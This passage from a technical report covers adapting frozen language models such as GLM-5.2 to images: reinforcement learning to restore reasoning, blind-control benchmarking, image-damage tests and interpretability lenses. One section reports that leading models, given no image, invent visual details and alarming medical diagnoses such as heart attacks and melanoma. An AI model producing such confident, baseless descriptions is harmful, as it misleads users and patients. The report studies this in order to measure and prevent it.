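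The developer also measured the projector's output on its own and found that it varied across the picture about 5,000 times as much as a random projector's. This variation was still growing, which the developer took as a sign that the drop was near. But the complete system did badly when asked where to click on screenshots. It gave a well-formed answer in 46 of 50 cases, and on a screen 1,000 units wide and high, these clicks missed their targets by an average of 564 units. That is more than the average distance between two random points on the screen, about 521 units.

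So the model had learned the format of the answers but very little about where things were in the image. The cause could be the removed experts, the compression, the data or too little training. Statistics of the adapter's output are a poor substitute for testing the model's answers against a control in which the image is missing or wrong.

### Why the adapter suppressed reasoning

GLM-5.2 and the Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before they answer, in a block between two markers. The training conversations had no reasoning, so Lee and colleagues began every reply with an empty block, with the closing marker directly after the opening one.

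This unintentionally taught the adapter to suppress reasoning. The empty reasoning block is part of the reply, so training rewards anything that makes the model close the block at once. Because the language model's weights are frozen, the adapter can do this only through the image tokens. These tokens come to work like an instruction to answer immediately, so the model does little or no reasoning on requests with images, even when the user has switched reasoning on.

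The smaller models were affected most. After supervised training, 19% of the 4-billion-parameter model's replies on MMMU-Pro contained any reasoning, compared with 81% for the 14-billion model and 62% for the 32-billion model. On BLINK, a test of basic visual skills such as judging depth, none of the 4-billion model's replies contained reasoning.

### Restoring it with reinforcement learning

Supervised training needs a correct reply for the model to imitate word for word. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and training makes the better ones more likely, so the builder only needs a way to score them. Lee and colleagues used 16,384 competition-style maths problems and turned each into an image. The text prompt only asks the model to solve the problem in the picture, so it can't find the answer without reading the image. The team kept only the problems that another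 model, GPT-5.6 Luna, could solve from the image alone.

The reward for a reply y is

R(y) = valid(y) · [0.25 · format(y) + 0.25 · reason(y) + 0.5 · correct(y)]

Each term is 1 or 0:

- **valid:** the reply has both some reasoning and a final answer.
- **format:** it has exactly one reasoning block, properly closed.
- **reason:** the block isn't empty.
- **correct:** GPT-5.6 Luna judges the answer equivalent to the reference, and the reply ended by itself.

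A correct answer without reasoning earns nothing, while a wrong answer with reasoning earns 0.5. Replies can have at most 6,144 tokens, and one that exceeds this limit usually earns nothing because its reasoning block never closes.

For each update, the system draws 64 problems and writes eight replies to each. It compares every reply with the others for the same problem:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

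Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update makes the tokens of a reply more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. To keep the changes moderate, it limits the weight of tokens that have already become much more likely since the reply was written, and penalises moving far from the previous behaviour. As before, only the projector changes. The learning rate is 0.00001, a thirtieth of the rate in supervised training.

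If all eight replies get the same reward, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training can therefore stall at the start if the model never reasons. In Baseten's first GLM-5.2 run, none of the replies in the first four batches of 512 contained reasoning. One reply in the fifth batch did, and reasoning soon became common. The formula may explain why one example can be enough. If only one of the eight replies gets a reward, its Aᵢ is about 2.6, however small the reward.

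Lee and colleagues' Qwen3 runs lasted 150 updates each. The average reward started at zero for the 4-billion-parameter model and at 0.72 for the 32-billion-parameter one. By the end, the runs' averages were within 0.14 of each other, and the 32-billion-parameter model had the highest, at about 0.80. Since reasoning in the right format earns at most 0.5, an average of 0.80 means that at least 60% of its answers were correct. A reward that stalls near 0.5 would be a bad sign, because a model can earn that much without reading the image.

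Software can also cause faults. One copy of the model usually generates the replies and another computes the gradients, and small numerical differences between them can spoil training. Lee and colleagues checked before each run that the two copies gave nearly the same log-probabilities. They also stopped an update if the judge failed.

The table shows the scores before and after reinforcement learning, in percent, with reasoning switched on in both cases. The BLINK scores are for the six tasks that use a single image.

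| Qwen3 model | MMMU-Pro, before | After | MMMU, before | After | BLINK, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 26.5 | 31.9 | 47.6 | 49.1 | 43.4 | 44.4 |
| 8 billion | 35.6 | 41.3 | 51.8 | 63.0 | 49.6 | 47.0 |
| 14 billion | 44.5 | 45.3 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| 32 billion | 44.4 | 43.4 | 64.1 | 64.2 | 49.9 | 52.6 |

The clear gains are on MMMU-Pro for the two smaller models, which had both mostly stopped reasoning, and on MMMU for the 8-billion-parameter model. The other changes are small enough to be chance. The pattern fits Lee and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning mainly brings back reasoning. It doesn't seem to have improved vision much, since BLINK scores hardly moved, but pictures of printed maths problems are unlikely to teach skills that BLINK tests, such as depth perception.

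A builder with a large model could reasonably skip this stage if switching reasoning on in the prompt is enough. Leaving the empty block out of the supervised loss might also avoid the problem, but Lee and colleagues don't report trying this.

### Compute

Lee and colleagues used about 5,900 GPU-hours for all their experiments, mostly on NVIDIA H100s, not counting preliminary and failed work. Alayrac and colleagues trained the largest Flamingo model on 1,536 Google TPU chips for 15 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. That is on the order of a hundred times as much chip time, though the comparison is rough because the chips differ.

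The saving probably comes mainly from using far fewer examples, since each training step still runs the whole language model. Zhang and colleagues found that freezing most of BLIP-2's adapter and training only its final linear layer would save 5.4% of the GPU time with a language model of 6.7 billion weights. With a model as large as GLM-5.2, shrinking the adapter would save an even smaller share.

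### A second adapter for GLM-5.2

A community project, *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)*, has also given GLM-5.2 vision, using different parts. It connects the frozen image encoder from Google's Gemma 4 to the unchanged language model through a two-layer network. Judging by its layer sizes, this network has about 94 million weights, nearly twice as many as Lee and colleagues' projector. Each image takes up at most 1,120 tokens.

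The developers warn that, by default, GLM-5.2's software can replace an image in the user's message with a note that the model can't see images. This fault would be easy to mistake for bad training. The server needs a particular setting to insert the image tokens instead of the note.

The system answered 468 of the 900 MMMU validation questions correctly, or 52.0%. It did best in the humanities and social sciences, with 70.8%, and worst in business, with 43.3%. The project is evidence that a builder can connect a different encoder to GLM-5.2, but it's a weak replication of the training recipe, because the developers don't describe their data or settings. They also don't report a score without images, and GLM-5.2 alone got 63.6% in Lee and colleagues' test, which used somewhat different questions and settings. The 52.0% therefore doesn't show how much the images helped.

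## Checking that the model uses the image

A system can score well on questions about pictures without using the pictures. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a text-only model with 3 billion weights on a large set of chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On a held-out test, it used regularities in the questions and answer options to outscore every leading image model in their comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

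A blind control measures how much of a score the text alone can produce. The tester gives the same system the same questions without the images and computes

image gain = accuracy with images − accuracy without images

When a projector feeds image tokens to a frozen language model, removing those tokens leaves the original text model. The blind score is therefore that model's score on the questions.

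### The control on MMMU and MMMU-Pro

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) collected about 11,500 questions with images from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. Some can be answered without the image. One asks for the five stages of a viral infection labelled in a figure, but only one of the options puts the stages in the right order. Llama-3-70B, a text-only model, picked that option in a reply that also mentioned the missing figure.

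In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give this example and describe a harder version of the test. They had four text-only models try each question ten times and discarded questions that at least three of the models usually got right. They also raised the number of options from four to ten, which makes guessing less likely to succeed. This left 1,730 questions.

Lee and colleagues ran the two tests and BLINK, the test of basic visual skills, on GLM-5.2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra, with and without images. All scores are percentages.

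| Test | Guessing | GLM-5.2, blind | GLM-5.2, with images | Nemotron, blind | Nemotron, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4 | 63.6 | 71.4 | 60.9 | 67.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 | 39.7 | 56.9 |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 56.6 |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 46.9 |

The images added 7.8 points to GLM-5.2's score on MMMU and 14.5 points on MMMU-Pro. Both gains are too large to be due to chance, since each score has a margin of error of about two to three points. But the 71.4% score alone would give a very misleading idea of how well the system sees.

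GLM-5.2 gained more from images on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU, but it also had more room to improve there. Without images, it missed 57.7% of the MMMU-Pro questions and 36.4% of the MMMU ones. As a share of what it had missed, the gain was 25% on MMMU-Pro and 21% on MMMU, so the larger gain doesn't mean that it used the MMMU-Pro images much better.

MMMU-Pro's filter is also less effective for newer models. GLM-5.2 scored 42.3% without images, more than three times what guessing would give, because it is much stronger than the models used for filtering in 2024. Asadi and colleagues found the same with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which answered between 45% and 50% of the questions correctly without images.

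When Baseten first announced its GLM-5.2 adapter, it reported a score of 55% on MMMU-Pro, which it called equivalent to Claude 4.5 Haiku. It did not report a blind score, which is the score without the images. The later control suggests that text alone could account for about 42 of the 55 points. Two systems with the same total score can depend on images to very different degrees.

### What the image gain leaves out

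The gain is a net figure. If an image corrects some answers and spoils others, then

image gain = (answers corrected − answers spoiled) / number of questions

A gain near zero can therefore mean that the model ignored the images, or that they helped and hurt equally often. To tell these apart, a tester has to compare the two answers to each question. *Mirage Probes* (2026) does this to label individual answers that probably didn't depend on the image.

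Lee and colleagues report how images changed GLM-5.2's scores in two MMMU subjects. In accounting, where the picture often contains numbers that the question doesn't repeat, the score rose from 36.7% to 56.7%. In art, it fell from 63.3% to 56.7%. These percentages fit 30 questions per subject, so the rise is six questions and the fall is two. A fall that small could easily be chance.

Image tokens can also affect the answer regardless of what the image shows. For example, supervised training taught the adapters to suppress reasoning. If some of that effect remains after reinforcement learning, it lowers the score with images and hides part of the benefit of their content. A second control with the wrong image would also help separate these two effects.

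The tester should remove the image without mentioning it, because telling the model that the image is missing lowers the blind score and makes the images look more useful than they are. Asadi and colleagues compared silent removal with the common practice of telling the model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three tests when told to guess, including in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro. GLM-5.2's default software could lower the score by accident, because it includes a note that the model can't see images. For their later control on GLM-5.3, Lee and colleagues sent no image and deleted its placeholder from the prompt.

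Some researchers prefer to remove the questions that models can answer without the image. B-Clean, a method from Asadi and colleagues, drops a question if any of the models being compared gets it right that way. It kept 428 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions when applied to GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, and Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 81.0% to 72.8%.

The filtered scores are useful for comparing those models but not as absolute measures of vision. The filter removed every question that a model had answered correctly without the image, so a model that ignored the images and repeated its blind answers would score zero on the rest. This probably explains why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on filtered MicroVQA, a five-option microscopy test where guessing should give about 20%.

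### Results by visual skill

MMMU mixes vision with academic knowledge, so it can't show which visual skills a system has. *BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) leaves less room for knowledge. It turns 14 standard computer-vision tasks into multiple-choice questions and reports that people average 95.7% on them. The blind scores in the table are close to guessing, so nearly all of a system's score above that level should come from the images.

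GLM-5.2 gained 9.2 points overall on the six single-image tasks. The largest gains were on spatial relation (+24.4), where the model has to identify how objects are placed relative to each other, and relative depth (+20.2), where it has to pick the closer of two marked points. It gained only 4.1 points on object localization, where it has to choose the correct box around an object.

Relative reflectance was the only single-image task on which GLM-5.2 scored lower with the image (28.4%) than without it (42.5%). The model has to decide which of two points has the darker surface, or whether they are similar (*Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, 2024). Guessing among the three options gives about 33%, so the model did worse than chance with the image.

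Lee and colleagues think that the text prior happened to favor the right answer and that reasoning about the image led the model away from it. Qwen3-32B scored 41.0% with the image, and they interpret this as a sign that the text prior overrode the information from the image.

Another of their own results casts doubt on the role of reasoning. In a separate experiment, they scored each answer option by the probability the model assigned it before writing anything. GLM-5.2 still got only 27.6% on this task, and Qwen3-32B got 29.9%. The image may instead lead both models directly to a wrong judgement. For example, a pale surface in shadow can look darker than a grey one in sunlight, and a model that compared only the brightness of the points would get such questions wrong. Nobody has tested this explanation.

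### Questions with several images

On the eight BLINK tasks with several images, GLM-5.2 gained 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error. It gained 13.0 points on semantic correspondence, which involves finding matching parts of different objects, but it did worse than its blind score on two of the tasks.

The model also gave no readable answer to 44.5% of these questions, compared with 1.7% when it received the same questions without images. The scoring software replaces an unreadable answer with a random choice, so the reported score mixes real answers with guesses:

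A = u · g + (1 − u) · r

The reported accuracy was 39.6%, and 44.5% of the answers were unreadable. If the unreadable answers are counted as guesses, which are right 37.1% of the time, the readable answers were about 41.6% accurate. This estimate assumes that unreadable answers were equally common in every task. Even so, it suggests that fixing the answer format wouldn't be enough, because the readable answers were barely better than guesses.

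Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to training, since every training conversation contained just one image. They conclude that models of any size don't learn to compare images from single-image training. This plausibly explains GLM-5.2's result, but Nemotron gained 8.8 points on the same tasks, even though 30.0% of its answers were unreadable. By the formula above, about 51% of its readable answers were correct. If Nemotron was also trained only on single images, as the shared dataset suggests, some ability to compare images can appear without direct training.

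Unreadable answers also made up 10.1% of GLM-5.2's answers on MMMU with images and at most 3% without them, so the 7.8-point gain may understate how much the images could help.

### The effect of language-model size

Lee and colleagues trained adapters for four Qwen3 models, which allows a controlled comparison of sizes. After the full recipe, the models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion weights scored 31.9%, 41.3%, 45.3% and 43.4% on MMMU-Pro.

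Blind scores stayed roughly flat within the Qwen3 family, so the rise from 4 to 14 billion weights reflects better use of the images, not just more knowledge. The small drop at 32 billion is within the margin of error, and the largest model left its training plateau late, so the drop doesn't prove that size stops mattering there.

GLM-5.2 and Nemotron scored about 12 points higher than the best two Qwen3 models, but this comparison isn't controlled. The two higher-scoring models come from other families and use a mixture-of-experts design. Their adapters were trained with different software, rewards and judges. During testing, they could generate up to 131,072 tokens per answer, compared with 6,144 for Qwen3. GLM-5.2 also has more stored knowledge, and its blind score of 42.3% is almost as high as Qwen3-32B's score with images.

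A larger language model seems to help less with basic perception. On the single-image BLINK tasks, the Qwen3 scores rose only from 44.4% to 52.6%, and GLM-5.2 got 50.9% despite having over 20 times as many weights as the largest Qwen3 model. This makes sense if these tasks depend mainly on the visual information from the encoder and adapter, since a stronger language model can't add to it.

### Comparison with earlier systems and with Kimi K2.6

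Most of the large increase in MMMU scores from the frozen systems of 2023 to 71.4% comes from the language model. Yue and colleagues also tested the language models inside BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 on text alone, which gives a rough blind control for both systems.

| System | Without images | With images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.0 | 27.6 | −3.4 |
| BLIP-2 | 31.2 | 34.0 | +2.8 |
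| GLM-5.2 with adapter | 63.6 | 71.4 | +7.8 |

GLM-5.2 scored 37.4 points higher than BLIP-2 with images and 32.4 points higher without them, so images added only about 5 points more to its score than to BLIP-2's. The comparison is approximate because the 2023 scores come from MMMU's test set and GLM-5.2's come from 805 of its validation questions. But it suggests that the early systems scored badly largely because their language models couldn't answer college-level questions, regardless of the capacity of their projectors.

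Kimi K2.6 is a better indication of what the encoder makes possible, since the GLM-5.2 adapter uses Kimi's encoder. NVIDIA's *moonshotai kimi k2 6* reports that Kimi scored 79.4% on MMMU-Pro, 22.6 points more than GLM-5.2. Lee and colleagues argue that the limit is the task, not the language model, because GLM-5.2 and Nemotron finished within 0.1 points of each other. Kimi's much higher score with the same encoder is strong evidence against this.

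The size of the gap is uncertain. Interfaze's *Kimi K2.6* describes Kimi's score as an average of three runs under the official MMMU-Pro protocol. Yue and colleagues define that protocol as the average of the ten-option test and a version in which the whole question is a screenshot or photo, but GLM-5.2 was tested only on the ten-option version. Kimi is also a different language model, and it has no published blind score to show how much it could answer from text alone. *Kimi K2.5* describes training the family's language model on images, while GLM-5.2's stayed frozen.

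### Training the projector for one skill

A low score on a visual skill doesn't prove that a frozen system can't learn it. Lee and colleagues trained the GLM-5.2 projector further on 1,000 examples of one skill at a time, for ten passes, while the encoder and language model stayed frozen. They built the examples with LIVR, an existing method. They then tested each projector on new examples of the same kind, on the matching BLINK task, and on the other 13 BLINK tasks.

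The BLINK tests merged each question's images into one picture and scored the answer options by probability, so unreadable answers couldn't occur. The scores aren't comparable with those above.

| Skill trained | New LIVR examples, before → after | Same BLINK task, before → after | Change on other 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual correspondence | 19.2 → 64.0 | 26.2 → 56.4 | +3.6 |
| Visual similarity | 60.8 → 89.2 | 57.8 → 84.4 | +5.9 |
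| Art style | 51.2 → 81.6 | 53.8 → 76.9 | +2.5 |
| Semantic correspondence | 26.0 → 45.6 | 23.7 → 40.3 | +7.4 |
| Object localization | 56.4 → 89.2 | 47.5 → 63.1 | +4.1 |
| Functional correspondence | 22.2 → 19.4 | 23.8 → 33.8 | +2.6 |
| Relative reflectance | 47.2 → 50.8 | 27.6 → 35.8 | +4.8 |
| Jigsaw | 42.4 → 81.6 | 50.7 → 56.7 | −0.2 |
| Counting | – | 40.0 → 45.8 | +2.8 |

The most impressive result is for visual correspondence, which means finding the same point in two views of a scene. The score more than doubled, so the encoder's features must already have contained much of the information needed, and the frozen language model could use it once the projector supplied it in a better form. Several of the skills involve comparing pictures, which supports the view that the original training data caused part of GLM-5.2's weakness in that area.

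Some of the gains reflect more than improvement in the trained skill. Training on semantic correspondence raised scores on that task by 16.5 points but also raised scores on the other tasks by 7.4, so perhaps half of the improvement came from getting better at this kind of multiple-choice question in general. Jigsaw scores rose by 39.2 points on new LIVR examples but by only 6.0 on BLINK, which suggests that the projector mostly learned the style of the training puzzles.

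The experiment has no blind control and only one run per skill. Still, the training almost never hurt performance on other visual tasks, so a builder who needs a particular skill can reasonably try training on 1,000 good examples before considering a larger change.

When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, most skills improved by similar amounts. But semantic correspondence gained only 1.4 points, and functional correspondence, which matches parts with the same use, fell by 2.3. A larger language model may help match parts by meaning or use, but the two models differ in more than size.

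### Noise and brightness

Damaging the image on purpose is another way to check that a system uses it. If accuracy stays the same however bad the picture becomes, the answers aren't coming from the picture. Lee and colleagues did this with GLM-5.3, which they connected to the same encoder using the GLM-5.2 recipe. On MMMU-Pro, it scored 62.9% with clean images and 41.9% without images, a gain of 21.0 points. (The settings differed from the GLM-5.2 test, so the larger gain isn't necessarily due to a better system.)

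Adding random noise to every colour value, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, made no clear difference to the MMMU-Pro score at standard deviations of up to 0.1. Neither did raising the brightness by up to 50%. Turning the pictures grey also had no clear effect (the score was 63.8%), so MMMU-Pro is a poor test of whether a system can see colour.

To find out how much damage makes performance break down, they tried stronger damage on 180 questions. They then confirmed the results for the two worst levels on the other 1,550 questions, so that chance results in the small sample couldn't distort the final figures.

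| Images | Accuracy on the 1,550 questions |
|---|---|
| Clean | 62.7 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 | 41.3 |
| 12 times the brightness | 45.2 |

With noisy images, the model was about as accurate as it was with no image. Accuracy was a little higher with images at 12 times their original brightness, perhaps because dark lines and text can remain visible even when most of an ordinary picture turns white.

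These tests cover only three kinds of damage. Blur, rotation, cropping and bad compression are common in users' photographs and may have different effects.

### Hallucination from the text prior

When the image tokens contain little useful information, the model may base its answer on the wording of the question and describe things that aren't in the picture. For instance, if asked what type of fracture an X-ray shows, the model is likely to describe a fracture whether or not the X-ray shows one.

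To test an extreme case, Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, sent them to models without any images, and counted how often the models described visual details with no sign of doubt. The leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did so more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions often used in benchmark tests raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

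The invented details can be serious. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from several kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing the images. The model diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, much more often than it reported normal findings. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming, baseless diagnosis.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that training rewards this behavior, because a model can often predict the right answer from the question without learning to use the image. Adapter training has the same weakness, since the loss covers only the text. But the models in this experiment weren't text models with a small adapter, so their rates may not apply to GLM-5.2.

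The software can check that an image arrived before it sends the question to the model. This is more dependable than reading the model's reasoning, because reasoning about an invented image looks much like reasoning about a real one.

### A short protocol

A builder can check a new adapter with four tests:

1. **Blind control.** Run every benchmark with and without images, using the same prompts and settings, and don't tell the model that the image is missing. Report both scores and the number of answers that the images corrected and spoiled. If the gain is small, add a run with the wrong images.
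2. **Scores for each skill.** Test depth, position, counting, reading and comparison between images separately, with a blind score for each. An average can hide a skill on which the image does harm.
3. **Unreadable answers.** Report their share for every test, with and without images. If the share rises when images are present, inspect the raw replies before blaming the model's vision.
4. **Text-only regression test.** Give the original model and the new system the same requests without images and compare their output probabilities. *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* lists its text and code results as identical to GLM-5.2's on the grounds that the weights are unchanged, but a different template, faulty serving software or compressed weights could still change the answers. Refusals need tests of their own, with images as well as text.

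## What the frozen model does with image vectors

GLM-5.2 learned only from text, but it can use vectors that don't correspond to any words to answer questions about a picture. Lee and colleagues consider two explanations. In the first, the image encoder and the adapter supply concepts such as "dog", and the language model only puts them into words. In the second, they supply simpler features, such as colours and textures, and the language model builds concepts from them over its 78 layers.

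A system that confuses foxes with dogs probably needs a better encoder and adapter if those parts produce its visual concepts. If the language model builds the concepts instead, a stronger language model might fix the problem.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the linear map that scores words after the language model's last layer and applies it to hidden states from earlier layers. If h(ℓ) is the hidden state at layer ℓ and u(w) is the row of the map for word w, then

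score of w = u(w) · h(ℓ)

With text, the lens often gives sensible words because training pushes the hidden states towards the next word. There was less reason to expect sensible words for image tokens, since the loss doesn't include predictions at their positions.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, found that the lens sometimes works for image tokens too. They applied it to LLaVA-1.5 on 170 photographs, each containing a fairly large object, and checked how many of the object's image tokens had its name as the top word. In the best layer for each photograph, an average of 23.7% did. That layer was usually late, on average number 25.7 of 33. For some tokens, the lens produced more specific words, such as parts of "diamond" for the pattern on a sweater. With Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model, it produced the right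 name for only 6.5% of the tokens. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) also examined LLaVA and found that the depth at which meaningful words appear varies from object to object.

These results suggest that the language model may build concepts gradually. But LLaVA's language model was trained on images, so it may behave differently from a frozen one.

Lee and colleagues applied the logit lens to GLM-5.2 with a picture of a dog on grass. For each image token, they compared the scores of "dog" and "grass". In the early layers, "grass" scored higher for almost every token, even on the dog's patches. "Dog" began to score higher on those patches only in the middle layers, much as in LLaVA.

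### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens decodes a hidden state without applying the remaining layers. An early layer may represent "dog" along a direction that later layers turn into the direction for the word. The lens would then fail to show "dog" even though the hidden state encoded it.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues published in 2026, tries to correct for this. Suppose the remaining layers simply multiplied the hidden state by a matrix J. The final score of word w would be

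u(w) · (J h(ℓ)) = (Jᵀ u(w)) · h(ℓ)

so Jᵀ u(w) is the direction at layer ℓ that the later layers turn into a high score for w. The logit lens is the special case in which J changes nothing.

Real layers aren't linear, so the lens uses derivatives, which describe how a small change in the hidden state would change the word's final score. These differ between inputs, and Lee and colleagues averaged them over 23 images:

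v(w, ℓ) = average of ∂(u(w) · h(final)) / ∂h(ℓ)

They then scored each image token by v(w, ℓ) · h(ℓ).

This gave the opposite result for the dog on the grass. By layer 12, "dog" won on the dog's patches. "Grass" still won on 70% to 90% of the grass patches, so the lens wasn't just favouring "dog" everywhere.

For a stricter check, Lee and colleagues used six photographs of dogs and six of cats, and computed

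margin = share of dog patches where "dog" beats "cat" − share of cat patches where "dog" beats "cat"

A lens that always favoured "dog" would get a margin of zero. The Jacobian lens distinguished the animals from the first layer onwards. The logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50, and until about layer 45 it gave "dog" even for the cats. Its early-layer results for GLM-5.2 therefore partly reflect which words score highly regardless of the picture.

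Lee and colleagues conclude that the concepts come from the encoder and adapter. The Jacobian lens supports this but can't prove it, because its derivatives include the later layers' computation. If the adapter delivered separate features for fur, ears and a snout, and later layers added them up to get "dog", the lens would still show "dog" in the early layers. The lens does show that the early hidden states contain enough information to tell a dog from a cat along a fixed direction.

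A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the vectors without using the language model's later layers, gives more direct evidence of what the adapter delivers. On the adapter's output, a probe separated patches of an object from background patches with an AUC of 0.96, meaning a random object patch would score higher than a random background patch 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the hidden states from all 78 layers of GLM-5.2 raised the AUC by at most 0.03.

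The language model therefore adds little to this distinction. However, telling an object from its background is easier than recognising what it is, and a score of 0.96 leaves little room for improvement. A probe trained to tell similar dog breeds apart would better test whether the later layers add anything.

### Comparing image tokens with words in context

The logit lens compares image tokens with words on their own. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, argue that words in context are a better match, because the hidden states inside a language model already contain information from the surrounding text. Their method works as follows:

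1. Run about three million short descriptions of image regions through the language model as text.
2. Store the hidden states of their words at eight different layers.
3. Take the hidden state of an image token and find the five stored states most similar to it, from any of those layers.
4. Use the matching words and their sentences to describe the image token.

For a patch of a clock tower, for example, the closest match was the word "clocks" in a description of a large tower.

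Krojer and colleagues trained adapters for nine combinations of a frozen language model and an image encoder, and also tested six existing systems. Each method gave five words for an image patch, and GPT-5 judged whether at least one of them fitted. On average, it accepted 68% of image tokens with LatentLens, 32% with a comparison to word embeddings and 24% with the logit lens.

The criterion was generous, because a word also counted if it was only loosely related to the patch or described something elsewhere in the picture. But an adapter trained for only 100 steps scored about 12%, so GPT-5 wasn't accepting every word. Its judgements also matched the researchers' in 84.4% of 1,020 cases.

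When image tokens first entered the language model, they most resembled the hidden states of words from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, rather than those from the first layers. An adapter apparently learns to produce vectors like those the model computes from text after several layers.

This could explain how GLM-5.2 uses image tokens that are no closer to its word embeddings than random vectors are. The word embeddings may be the wrong thing to compare them with. Nobody has run LatentLens on GLM-5.2, though, and results vary between models. In systems built on OLMo-7B, between 34% and 62% of image tokens had a fitting word among the nearest embeddings, but in those built on Qwen2-7B, fewer than 20% did.

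Krojer and colleagues also varied the adapter and its training for one pair of models. Replacing the three-layer adapter with a single linear map lowered the share of interpretable tokens by only 0.2 points. Training the adapter to answer "top" or "bottom" to questions about an object's position, rather than to write captions, lowered it by 34.2 points. The resemblance to words therefore seems to depend on training the adapter to describe pictures.

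An encoder's image tokens can resemble fitting words even if the encoder wasn't trained on captions. Tokens from DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, did so about as often as those from the other encoders. However, the systems with DINOv2 averaged only 4.4 out of 10 for caption quality, compared with 6.8 for those with CLIP or SigLIP. Evidently, an interpretable token can lack details that a good caption needs. Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether the words they found affect what a system writes.

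### Image tokens stay separate from text

Lee and colleagues measured how similar image and text tokens are inside GLM-5.2. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of each group and computed the cosine similarity of the two averages:

| Position in GLM-5.2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Input | 0.02 |
| Layer 12 | 0.46 |
| Layer 77, the last | 0.91 |

The average image-token and text-token vectors are almost at right angles at the input and point in nearly the same direction at the end. Lee and colleagues describe this as the image tokens merging with the text. But when they plotted individual tokens along the directions in which the tokens vary most, the two groups overlapped only partly at the last layer and remained largely separable.

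Both results can be true at once. If one group of vectors lies near (10, 1) and another near (10, −1), the cosine similarity of their averages is about 99/101, or 0.98, because both have the same large first number. The sign of the second number still separates the groups perfectly. A high similarity between averages therefore doesn't mean that the language model treats an image token like a word. This also matters for safety, because refusals depend on a direction in the hidden states that the model learned from text.

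The rising similarity also doesn't show whether the image tokens or the text tokens are changing. In the frozen models that Krojer and colleagues examined, image tokens changed little. Their similarity to their own input vectors often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. If the same is true of GLM-5.2, most of the rise may come from changes in the text tokens.

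A language model that changes the image tokens only slightly can do less to build concepts at those positions. It could still combine visual information at the word positions, which can attend to the image tokens. None of these lenses would detect that, because both Lee and colleagues and Krojer and colleagues applied them only to image tokens.

In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) found an even clearer separation in frozen models with up to 7 billion weights. They gave the models images, video and sound through trained adapters. Each kind of input, including text, occupied its own narrow range of directions. In Vicuna, the similarity between text and the other inputs was only about 0.1 in the hidden states that pass from layer to layer.

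The similarity was much higher inside the layers, at about 0.45 straight after attention. Shukor and Cord think this is why a frozen model can handle such different inputs. Each layer first normalises its input, which brings the vectors to similar lengths, and then makes only a small change. The same layer can therefore process an image token and a word similarly without making them alike.

They also looked for separate parts of the network that handle images. For each task, they selected the weights that mattered most, judged by the size of each weight and the strength of its input. The selections for two sets of questions about photographs overlapped by 0.69, which is the number of weights in both selections divided by the number in either. The overlap between one of those sets and a sound-captioning task was almost as high, at 0.67.

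Some overlap is inevitable, because a large weight is large for every input, and even two random selections of 70% of the weights would overlap by 0.54. Stronger evidence comes from removing the 30% of weights that mattered least for one task and testing the model on another. Captioning images with the weights selected for OKVQA lowered the score by only about one CIDEr point. Even selecting weights by their importance for sound or plain text generally did little harm. The frozen models therefore seem to process images mostly with the weights they use for text.

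### Changing the image tokens

A lens or probe can find information that the model never uses. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change the image tokens and see whether the answer changes.

Neo and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 by replacing the image tokens of one object and their immediate neighbours, about 33 tokens in all, with an average image token. In 72% of cases, LLaVA no longer mentioned the object when describing the picture. Replacing 40 random tokens had this effect in only 2% of cases. LLaVA therefore gets most of its information about an object from the tokens at the object's location.

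They also blocked attention between those tokens and the position that produces the answer. Blocking it in the first ten layers made no difference. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 lowered accuracy by 18%, and blocking it in all layers lowered accuracy by 33%. LLaVA mostly retrieves the object's identity in the middle and later layers, but the information could have been in the image tokens much earlier.

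Lee and colleagues tried to change what GLM-5.2 recognises. At one layer, they added the Jacobian lens direction for "cat" to the image tokens that covered a dog:

h ← h + α · s · v / ‖v‖

Here v is the direction for "cat", s is the average length of the hidden states being changed, and α sets the strength. With α at 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical hidden state at those positions. The experiment covered 12 images at two layers each, or 24 cases.

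After the change, the model scored "cat" above "dog" as the answer in 22 to 24 of the 24 cases, and its written answers changed to "cat" too. The model still named the animal's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases, so the change didn't destroy the rest of the information about the animal. The method also turned cats into dogs, and it worked for other kinds of object and with a different wording of the question.

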